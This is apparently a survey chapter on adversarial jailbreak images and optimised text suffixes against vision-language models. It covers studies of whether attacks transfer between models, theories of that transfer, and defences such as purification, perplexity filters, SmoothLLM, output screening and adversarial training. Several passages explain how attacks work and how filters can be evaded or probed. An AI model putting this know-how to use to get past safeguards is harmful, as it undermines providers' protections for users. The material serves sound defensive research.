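In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, on more than 40 open VLMs, and came to a different conclusion. Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection whose members differ in encoder, language model or training data. The researchers built 18 of the models themselves, using newer language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma. They scored the answers with the language model Claude 3 Opus and counted an attack as successful only if the answers were both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful goal.

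Researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was made on, but the images did not transfer to other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with the attacked one. Whether the language model had received safety training made no difference, and neither did the starting image or the choice among three collections of requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues optimised single images against eight models at once, using three different groups of eight. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. Each image jailbroke every model in its group, even on new requests, but none outside it. This suggests that the images did not exploit a weakness common to all VLMs.

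The search succeeded on every model it had access to, so a weak search can't explain these failures. But Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out transferable jailbreak images, and they note that a different optimisation method might have changed the results.

Researchers did find transfer between nearly identical models. In one test, four VLMs started from the same encoder, language model and random values in the projection layer, but three were trained on additional data. An image made on the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Further training reduced the effect. When the researchers attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the image on the same model after three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

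Another near-copy resisted completely. It had the same starting point, but its developers had first trained the projection layer alone, then together with the language model. Images made by attacking eight close relatives at once worked almost as well as a direct attack on most of the remaining relatives, but still did not work on this one. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that whether an attack transfers depends largely on how a model feeds image vectors into its language model.

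An outsider will rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model. Attacks that transfer between near-copies are a greater concern for a company that trains an open model a little further and keeps the new weights secret, because attackers can use the original as a close surrogate. The experiments did not include such a product.

All of these VLMs attach a separate encoder to a language model. *Chameleon*, a family of open models from Meta, instead processes images and text together from the start. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports that jailbreak images also fail to transfer between Chameleon models.

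### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. An image that makes a model's continuations more toxic but no more likely to contain dangerous instructions succeeds on Qi and colleagues' measure and fails on Schaeffer and colleagues'. The increases of 9 to 12 points in the pairings with LLaVA could therefore be real without producing any effect that the second study measured. Random sampling also made Schaeffer and colleagues' attack success rates vary by about 10 points on many models even without an attack, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

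The relationship between the models better explains the large increases between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Both use Vicuna with its weights unchanged, while Prismatic's training adjusts the language model along with the projection layer. Two Prismatic models can therefore start from the same language model and end up with different versions of it, which may explain the finding that a shared language model did not help. Neither study tested whether this difference matters.

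The two studies also optimised their images for different outputs. Qi and colleagues targeted 66 hostile sentences, without any accompanying request, while Schaeffer and colleagues targeted answers to harmful requests. A direct test would score the same images on the same models for both kinds of output.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) retested Qi and colleagues' attack on newer open models, using Qwen2-VL as the surrogate. On two collections of requests, the average success rates on the other models were 41.5% and 5.6% with the attack, compared with 40.6% and 6.0% without it. These results can't show whether successful images transfer, because the image also failed on Qwen2-VL itself. On the first collection, that model complied with 1.0% of requests under attack and 18.4% without it.

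Scoring rules can also make transfer appear where there is none. Schaeffer and colleagues examined a 2024 study by Niu and colleagues, which reported that jailbreak images transferred to several open VLMs. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and gave no refusal rates for ordinary images. In their paper's example, LLaVA invented a scandal about a politician when given a jailbreak image and a request for fake news. Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request without an image and got nearly the same story.

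### Why jailbreak images may not transfer

One explanation for the poor transfer is that images give the attacker too much freedom. Schaeffer and colleagues' images could have about 10^1,900,000 different contents, while a GCG suffix of 20 tokens allows roughly 10^100. The optimiser may therefore find an image that exploits peculiarities of the attacked models and fails on others. This would explain why eight models were as easy to attack at once as one. It can't be the whole explanation, because altered images do transfer between classifiers, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7,400 possible contents, far more than the suffix.

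Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different explanation. They distinguish attacks on the data that all models share from attacks on a model's internal representation of that data. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its representation of the input x, a list of numbers, and w contains the weights that turn this list into an output. A second network can give the same output for every input and still arrange its numbers differently. In a toy case with two numbers, the first network reads its output from the first number. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and reads its output from the second. Any change to x affects both outputs equally. But adding 3 to the first number inside each network raises the first network's output by 3 and leaves the second's unchanged.

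In general, let an invertible matrix Q describe the difference between the two arrangements. A change δ to the representation raises the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second averages zero. Its typical size, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is

√(2 / (πH)),

where H is the number of values in the representation. For H = 4,096 this is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

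Experiments with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random training seed fit this account. Changes to the pixels worked nearly as well on the other classifiers as on the original, while changes to the internal layers mostly did not transfer.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an altered image acts more like an intervention in the language model's activations than a change to its data, which is text, even though the image's pixels are data that VLMs share. Each VLM's projection layer arranges the image vectors in its own way. When Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors after this layer, they found no two models with similar ones.

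They also tested text attacks on 16 Prismatic models, optimising suffixes against two models at a time and trying them on the other 14 without any image. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and were generally higher on models with the same language model as the attacked pair. Jailbreak images had failed to transfer within the same collection, so the choice of models can't explain the difference between images and text.

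The theory also fits the finding that attacks can transfer between near-identical models. Gupta and colleagues trained one small Llama model further on three different datasets, producing 13 versions. The average cosine similarity between the representations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Optimised soft tokens, which usually failed on other models, transferred well between these versions.

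The proof assumes that two networks differ only in how they arrange their representations, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ in other ways. They also didn't study models like Chameleon.

### The dispute over text suffixes

One of the largest tests of whether text jailbreaks transfer between models found that they do so unreliably, although Gupta and colleagues treat this transfer as well established. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) used GCG to make suffixes on three sets of surrogate models that the original GCG study had found effective, then tried them on 13 open models. They subtracted each model's success rate without a suffix so that a model that already complied would not count as jailbroken.

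The suffixes transferred to some models, such as Koala and MPT-7B-Chat, but not to others. The average increase was close to zero on all six models whose safety training had used people's preferences between answers (versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling). Suffixes did not even transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Two other text attacks gave similarly inconsistent results.

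Some of these failures are weak evidence about transfer. Suffixes made on the larger Llama 2 model raised the attack success rate on that same model by an average of only 4 points, so there was little success to carry over. The results for suffixes made on Vicuna are more informative, because those suffixes worked on their surrogate models.

Using the original study's requests and scoring rule, Meade and colleagues got similar results on the models it had tested and confirmed transfer to GPT-3.5. They found little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that the studies disagree mainly because theirs included more models with thorough safety training. They also warn that OpenAI may have blocked known suffixes or added filters, which makes failures on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hard to interpret.

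Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied when suffixes transfer to other requests and models. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes also transferred better from Llama 3.2, which refuses more reliably, to a Qwen model than the other way around.

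The model's internal refusal signal explained part of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one request to another. Requests that activated the signal weakly were easier to attack, and suffixes that suppressed it strongly worked on more requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation. These are correlations within models, so they explain transfer between requests better than transfer between models.

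The two studies are compatible. Ball and colleagues had thousands of suffixes, so they could find many that transferred, while Meade and colleagues asked whether a few independent attempts would reliably produce one that did. An attacker who can try many suffixes on a model with hidden weights needs only one that works, but the provider may notice the failed attempts.

More recent results also depend heavily on the model. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* disputes the claim that optimised suffixes transfer poorly and reports success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 86% on GPT-4o-mini. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences, one attack that requires open weights succeeded in 88% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 11% on GPT-4o and under 2% on Claude Sonnet 4. High success rates on GPT-3.5 are therefore a poor predictor of success rates on other commercial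 models.

### False descriptions of images

Jailbreaks transfer much less well than attacks that only make a model misdescribe an image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that a single altered image led several commercial models to describe the same false scene. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports attacks of this kind on Grok 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) found false descriptions and image moderation failures in leading commercial models, but warns that its success rates may not apply to other models or applications.

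Attacks can also carry over when they aim to change a score rather than a description. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), figures altered with PGD to make an AI reviewer rate a scientific paper more highly also raised the scores from other open models in every pairing tested.

These results limit how far Gupta and colleagues' explanation applies. The altered images pass through each model's own encoder and projection layer, yet they have similar effects on different models, probably because all VLMs learn to recognise the same things in pictures. If several encoders represent an altered image as a dog, each model's projection layer will convert that representation into one the language model also processes as a dog. Nothing comparable in training would make the same image vectors weaken refusals in different models.

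Hiding a model's weights offers less protection against a third party who wants to mislead an honest user than against a malicious user who wants an image that jailbreaks the model.

### Jailbreaks of commercial models in 2026

Jailbreak images have now shown some transfer to commercial models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports an average success rate of 32.3% on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, compared with 20.0% without an attack. Success rose by 10 to 14 percentage points on each model. Changes to the wording of the requests may account for some of the increase, since they raised success on some open models even without the image. The test also excluded the most harmful requests, and all three models are small, inexpensive ones that their developers have since replaced. The results show that hidden weights do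 not rule out transfer, but they provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

An attacker can also query the target model directly instead of using a surrogate. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) reports success rates of 83% on InstructBLIP, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4 without computing gradients. These are older open models, and the attack relies on the probabilities they assign to particular answers, so the result does not show that the attack would work on a chatbot that returns only text.

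Other jailbreaks need neither altered images nor access to the weights. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested commercial models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models have hidden weights, so hiding the weights can't explain the difference.

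## Filtering and cleaning inputs and outputs

A company that runs a VLM on its own servers can check each request before the model receives it and each answer before the user does. It can also clean the image, or ask the model the question several times in different forms and compare the answers. These steps don't change the model's weights, so a company that builds on another developer's model can use them too. But as Qi and colleagues point out, anyone who runs a downloaded copy can skip them.

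### Cleaning the image

The easiest way to clean an image is to save it again as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, including part of the perturbation. Xu and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5 against perturbations of up to ε = 2/255. The model's accuracy on questions about attacked pictures rose from 45% to 68%, compared with 86% on unaltered pictures. Random changes to the image did about as well, at 70%.

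Compression stops helping as the perturbation budget grows. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored LLaVA's captions by their similarity to human ones. The model scored 115.5 on unaltered pictures. Under attack, with a trainable form of JPEG compression as the defense, it scored 106.4 at a budget of 2/255, 77.2 at 4/255 and 5.0 at 16/255.

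Diffusion purification copes with larger perturbations. A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures, and developers mostly use such models to generate images from pure noise. DiffPure, a method from 2022, adds noise to the uploaded image and then has a diffusion model take it out again. The noisy image is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · η

where x₀ is the uploaded image, η is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and αₜ sets how much of the original remains. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the noise level √(1 − αₜ) is 0.5. The original then keeps 87% of its contrast. A perturbation of 16/255, which is 0.125 on this scale, shrinks to 0.11, so the noise is more than four times as large.

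Added noise only partly explains how the diffusion model removes an adversarial perturbation. In the toy classifier for 3s and 7s, noise alone would hardly have helped, because random changes largely cancelled out across the pixels while the adversarial ones added up. The diffusion model also rebuilds the kind of detail found in ordinary pictures, which does not include adversarial patterns. On real VLMs, however, noise alone does help. Malik and colleagues found that it raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders, though not against an attacker who knows the whole defence.

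Qi and colleagues applied DiffPure to their universal images for MiniGPT-4 and repeated the test with 1,225 text openings. The table gives the share of toxic continuations, which was 34.8% with the unaltered panda photograph.

| Adversarial image | Not cleaned | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
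| ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

At ε = 64/255, cleaning reduced the share from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, close to the figure for the ordinary photograph. The weakest perturbation was harder to remove, and 15 of the 19 percentage points it had added remained after cleaning at the lowest noise level. This is odd because noise should mask a weak perturbation most easily, and Qi and colleagues don't explain it. They tested one image per perturbation budget, so this result may reflect a quirk of that image.

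Even perfect cleaning only restores the model's ordinary behaviour. For MiniGPT-4, that still meant toxic text in about a third of these continuations.

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image, which may be too much for some and too little for others. Fu and colleagues' method, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps and compares the encoder's output after each step with its output after the previous one. When the two are nearly the same (a cosine similarity of 0.96), it stops adding noise and the diffusion model removes the noise. In a small jailbreak test, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16 of 40 requests with an unaltered image, 24 with an adversarial one and 14 with the adversarial image after cleaning. The difference between 14 and 16 is too small to be meaningful.

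Purification takes time and removes detail from images. DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image and DiffPure 2.3. On unaltered pictures, DiffPure lowered LLaVA's accuracy on general questions from 74.5% to 67.3%, and on questions about writing in the picture from 37.1% to 20.9%. DiffCAP lowered accuracy less, to 70.3% and 28.3%. A diffusion model that redraws fine detail can easily spoil small letters. The provider doesn't know which images carry an attack and has to clean them all, so accuracy would fall far more for a service that reads receipts than for one that describes holiday photographs.

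Other methods clean the encoder's vectors instead of the pixels. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compares defences for CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, on image labelling. Under attacks with a budget of 1/255, undefended CLIP labelled 1.0% of pet photographs correctly. The best defence that did not change CLIP's weights reached 77.2%, and the best encoder trained on adversarial examples reached 41.2%.

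Defences that work for image labelling may not work for models that generate text. Fu and colleagues tested CLIPure, a vector-cleaning method, against perturbations of size 2/255. With CLIPure, CLIP labelled 80.8% of images correctly, but LLaVA's captions scored only 4.9, compared with 4.0 without a defence. They suggest this is because CLIPure cleans only the vector that summarises the whole image. Labels depend on that vector, but captions depend mostly on the vectors for individual patches.

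### Filters for improbable text

A language model can measure how improbable a text is, which helps to detect GCG's gibberish suffixes. The perplexity of a text with n tokens is

exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

and a filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Suppose each token of an ordinary request has a probability of 0.1 and each token of a suffix 0.0001. A request of 20 ordinary tokens has a perplexity of 10, and adding a suffix of 20 tokens raises it to 316. If the request has 180 ordinary tokens, the same suffix raises the perplexity only to 20, which many harmless texts would exceed. A windowed filter therefore checks short stretches separately. A window of ten tokens inside the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000 however long the rest of the request is.

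Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the filter on five open chat models. The windowed filter caught every request with a GCG suffix. The simple one caught all of them on four models and 99% on the fifth. Both let through every harmful request without a suffix, because Jain and colleagues had set the threshold just high enough to pass them all. The filter detects only signs of optimisation, so identifying harmful requests is left to the model.

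On average, the simple filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one 8.9%. The rates ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on the model that computed the probabilities. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject about one harmless request in ten. They suggest passing flagged requests to another defence, such as paraphrasing, in which a second language model rewrites the request. This usually preserves the meaning of an ordinary instruction but changes the exact tokens that an adversarial suffix depends on. Paraphrasing can make answers worse, which is a reason to apply it only to flagged requests.

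*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar pattern for instructions that a third party hides in an email. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish and poorly against one that produces readable text. Computer code, web addresses and mathematics can also trigger it, since they are naturally improbable. The filter may add almost no computing time, because the model already calculates the probabilities it uses.

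Perplexity filters do nothing against an altered image, because the language model assigns no probability to image vectors.

### Voting over altered copies

Optimised suffixes are also fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes, and some types of change cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. A language model can often still understand a request with a few wrong letters.

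SmoothLLM is a defence against adversarial suffixes. It makes N copies of the whole request, changes a fixed share of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on all of them. A judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that agree with the majority. The method doesn't require finding the suffix or detecting whether there is one.

If a single altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, and N is odd, the vote defeats it with probability

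Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8, five copies raise the chance of a harmless answer to 94% and eleven copies to 99%. With α = 0.4, five copies lower it to 32%. Voting therefore amplifies whatever the single copies do, and the defence depends on changing enough characters to bring α well above one half.

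Robey and colleagues calculate α assuming that a suffix always fails once k of its characters have changed. This holds only approximately in their measurements, where a few altered suffixes still worked. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) develops a probabilistic guarantee for the same defence.

Using N copies also requires computing and judging N answers, although Robey and colleagues found that even one extra run could improve robustness up to twentyfold. The typing errors make ordinary answers worse too, a loss that Robey and colleagues call modest but not negligible. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the trade-off unfavourable and instead proposes rewriting the copies in ways that preserve their meaning.

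SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing barely improved accuracy against altered images. In Xu and colleagues' test, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model answered 44.5% of questions correctly under attack. The best version of SmoothLLM raised this to 45.4%, and the best version of semantic smoothing raised it to 45.6%. Both methods run the model on several copies of the question, but every copy came with the same adversarial image, so the answers tended to share the same error.

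### Splitting up a question about an image

Xu and colleagues' own method, PDA, also leaves the image unchanged, but it changes the question much more. A language model that doesn't see the image writes five paraphrases of the question, then breaks each into three simple questions about single facts. The VLM answers all fifteen. The language model combines each group of three into one answer, and a majority vote among the five picks the final answer. In one example, an attacked model mistook a T-shirt for jeans, and questions about the type of garment and the part of the body it covers restored the correct answer.

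With this method, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered 75.4% of the questions correctly under attack at 2/255 and about 72% at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed. The gain was much smaller for captions, whose similarity to human descriptions rose from 0.753 to 0.774 under attack, compared with 0.858 without an attack.

Part of the improvement under attack may come from better questions and help from a second model, which apparently make the VLM more accurate in general. On a set of synthetic pictures, PDA raised the share of objects that the model named correctly from 24.8% to 57.0% under attack, but also from 62.5% to 75.8% on unaltered pictures. The same may be true of the commercial models in the study. PDA raised GPT-5's accuracy from 81% to 90% on images that Xu and colleagues had optimised on LLaVA, but they give no figure for GPT-5 on unaltered images.

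The full PDA method took 15.5 seconds per picture on the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence. A light version that only paraphrases and votes took 5.5 seconds but recovered less accuracy on general questions. On these questions, JPEG compression alone improved accuracy by 23 points, compared with 30 for PDA. Combining PDA with random changes to the image gave the highest accuracy, 80%.

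All these tests measured whether models answered correctly. When an attack makes a model misread a picture, the answers to several simple questions can outvote the mistake, but it is unclear whether this would also restore a refusal that an attack had suppressed.

### Screening requests and answers

A provider can also run a separate classifier on the model's inputs, its outputs or both. The classifier estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and the provider blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Some providers use a small specialised network as the classifier, and others use a second language model.

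An input screen has to recognise harm in whatever form the user submits it. A request with a GCG suffix still contains the request in plain words, and the attacker optimised the suffix against the model, not the screen. Images are harder to screen because part of the request may be in the picture. In *DefenSee*, Wang, Fok and Thing (2025) transcribe several variants of the image into text and check whether the image and text are consistent. They report that this reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on MiniGPT-4 to below 1.7%. The test collection, MM-SafetyBench, pairs harmful requests with related pictures or pictures of words, so the result is only weak evidence about images altered by PGD. An altered image might also mislead the model that transcribes it, since images that make one model give a false description often do the same to others.

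An output screen avoids this difficulty because its classifier uses only the model's answer, not the image or the request, to estimate harm. If an altered image, a suffix and a handwritten role-play prompt all produce the same dangerous instructions, the screen gives the same verdict on all three. A company that already screens the answers of a text-only model can therefore use the same classifier for a VLM.

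Because the classifier judges the output without seeing the request, it can't always tell whether a reply is harmful. "Yes, that amount is enough" may be harmless or dangerous, depending on the question. Showing the classifier the request as well would settle such cases, but it would also let the attacker's text influence the verdict. Output screens are also of little use against a third party who wants a false description. The sentence about a giraffe drinking from a bucket looks harmless to any classifier that doesn't receive the image of the horses. Purification is the better defence here, because the diffusion model works the same way whatever the attacker's goal.

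Classifiers also differ in what they label harmful. When Qi and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4 at ε = 64/255, Perspective flagged 6.6% of the continuations as threats, while Detoxify, a second classifier, flagged only 3.2%. The researchers warn that false alarms make a model less useful and can introduce bias.

### The base-rate problem

False alarms matter so much because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and a filter flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8.3% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

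In general, the share of correct flags is

d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

where b is the share of harmful requests, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms. When b is small, f matters far more than d. Raising detection to 100% in the example would lift the share of correct flags only to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would lift it to 47%. With the windowed perplexity filter's average rate of 8.9%, the provider would flag more than 88,000 harmless requests to find at most 1,000 harmful ones.

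A second filter can remove most of the false alarms. If the provider passes the 10,890 flagged requests to another filter with the same error rates, and the two make their mistakes independently, 810 harmful and about 100 harmless requests remain, so 89% of the flags are now correct. However, the provider now misses 190 harmful requests instead of 100. The second filter can be slow and expensive because it processes only about 1% of the traffic. False alarms also do less harm if the provider paraphrases flagged requests instead of rejecting them, because users still get an answer, though it may be slightly worse.

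An attacker who gets past the filter 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. But on average, nine of those tries will raise a flag, and a provider can count flags per account. A harmless user who makes ten requests would get three or more flags only about once in 9,000 cases. That figure also assumes independent errors, which is often unrealistic, since a programmer who pastes code into every request could set off a perplexity filter each time.

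## Training models to resist altered images and text

Developers can train a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, instead of filtering its inputs and outputs. This method, called adversarial training, also works for VLMs, but it takes a lot of computation, somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and protects best against the kind of attack used in training.

### The worst image within the budget

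Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst altered version of each example. Mądry and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2017:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, q, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

To train a vision-language model (VLM) on an image x, a question q and the correct answer y, the developer first runs projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a perturbation δ that raises the loss. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ and repeats both steps on the next examples. Old perturbations lose their effect as the weights change, so every update needs a new search.

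The toy classifier for cats and dogs used all 150,528 pixel values and gave one photograph of a cat a score of 4.0. A second classifier might use only 10,000 of those values, with weights of the same size, and give the cat a score of 2.5. On the unaltered photograph, the first classifier has the lower loss, 0.02 compared with 0.08, so ordinary training favors it. But with ε = 8/255, an attacker can lower the first score by 4.7 and the second by only 0.3. The losses are then 1.12 and 0.11, so adversarial training favors the second classifier. It is less certain about ordinary photographs because it does not use evidence that is useful but easy to manipulate.

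Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a k-step search takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. In a VLM, every step also runs forwards and backwards through a language model with billions of parameters. Training must also cover more cases than it would for a classifier, because a perturbation that is harmless with one question may do a lot of harm with another. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes adversarial training from scratch as computationally intensive and presents fine-tuning, a short round of further training, as a less demanding option. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also rejects separate training for each task as too resource-intensive. Its method fine-tunes the vision encoder once and puts it into an existing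 VLM.

### A robust encoder for an existing model

The best-known encoder of this kind is FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made from CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA. Let φ₀ be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and φ the copy in training. The loss for an image x is

L(x) = max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Training therefore pulls the new encoder's embedding of the perturbed image towards the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. Suppose the original encoder represents a photograph as (3, 1), and the worst perturbation moves the new encoder's output to (0, 5). The loss is the squared distance between them, 3² + 4² = 25. If training brings the worst output to (2.5, 1.5), the loss falls to 0.5. Because the loss is the maximum over all allowed perturbations δ, including δ = 0, a small loss also keeps the embeddings of unaltered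 images close to the originals, so the projection layer and the language model can stay as they are.

An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trained CLIP to classify attacked photographs into the fixed categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this can distort the embeddings of anything outside those categories. Classification also depends only on an embedding's direction, so training may change its length arbitrarily, which matters because LLaVA uses both. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning on a stand-in classification task weakens the encoder and limits how far its robustness carries over to other data.

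FARE needs no labels or captions. Its search takes ten PGD steps per image, but each step runs only the encoder, and two passes through ImageNet were enough. The training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, with captions scored by their similarity to human-written ones.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attack at 4/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attack at 4/255 |
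|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE preserved more of the model's performance on unaltered images than TeCoA did and was about as robust. But the attack still cut FARE's caption score by more than half, even when the changes to the image were no larger than those used in training.

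FARE did much better against attackers who wanted the model to write a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force six different outputs on 25 pictures each, with ε = 4/255. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP, and none succeeded against the version of FARE trained with the same ε. They ran the attack for an unusually long time because shorter runs succeed much less often and would have overstated the model's robustness. An attacker could still spoil the description of a picture, but could not choose what the model wrote instead.

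Images optimised against LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder hardly affected LLaVA with the robust FARE encoder. This protection holds only while attackers optimise against a different encoder from the one in use, and the robust encoders are public, so attackers can optimise images against them directly.

### What robust encoders lose

Even without an attack, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about writing in a picture fell from 37.1% with the original CLIP to 27.6% with FARE. The model also became more likely to report objects that weren't there. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that robust versions of CLIP do worse than the ordinary one in most cases when images vary in natural ways. For example, when Malik and colleagues added artificial fog to photographs, the caption score fell by 14% from the lightest to the heaviest fog with the ordinary encoder, and by 84% with FARE. But robust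 encoders handled JPEG compression better than the ordinary one.

Banerjee and Saifuddin compared questions about single objects with questions about relations, such as whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA with FARE was 10% less accurate on objects and 17% less accurate on relations than the ordinary model was without an attack. Most of the loss on relations came from the fine-tuning, which lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 50.2% before any attack. The attack then lowered it to 47.8%.

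SLADE, a newer robust encoder, lost no overall accuracy on the unaltered pictures in that study and matched FARE under attack, at about 54%. It seems to offer a better tradeoff than FARE, although the attack was fairly weak. The undefended LLaVA still answered 43% of the attacked questions correctly, whereas stronger attacks bring it close to zero.

### Adversarial pretraining

FARE has to imitate the original CLIP so that existing VLMs can use it. Malik and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this requirement limits how robust an encoder can become, so they dropped it. They took public encoders that had been trained on adversarial examples from the start, using image–text pairs from the web. They then built a VLM around each encoder with LLaVA's usual two-stage training, so that the projection layer and the language model learned to use the new embeddings.

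To predict which encoders would suit a VLM, they fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's, then tested how well the converted features could be used to label attacked images. Encoders with large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text did best, and these encoders also did best when later used inside LLaVA.

The next table gives averages over two caption datasets and four question datasets. The attack is strong, with ε = 8/255, twice the budget used in training. FARE's scores differ from those above partly because the researchers retrained it for larger images.

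| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained adversarially on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial pretraining on image–text pairs | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training inside LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

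Compared with FARE, adversarial pretraining raised the caption score under attack by more than 28 points and accuracy on questions by almost 12 points. It also lowered performance on unaltered images less. With a larger encoder of the same kind, the average caption score on unaltered images was 100.0, nearly the same as with the original CLIP.

Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images and text together is the critical factor in resisting attacks and that scale alone is not enough. The claim about pretraining has reasonable support, because two larger encoders that were fine-tuned on ImageNet labels after similar pretraining did worse under attack than the smaller encoder without that fine-tuning. The claim about scale is less certain, because the only image-only encoder they put into LLaVA was smaller and trained on far less data. A large image-only encoder would be a fairer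 test.

The comparison with FARE is also unequal because adversarial pretraining requires much more computation. FARE adds a fraction of a percent to the computation already used to train CLIP, while adversarial pretraining searches for perturbations during web-scale training. A developer can avoid that computation by downloading an encoder already trained this way, but still has to train the rest of the VLM around it.

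### Training the rest of the model

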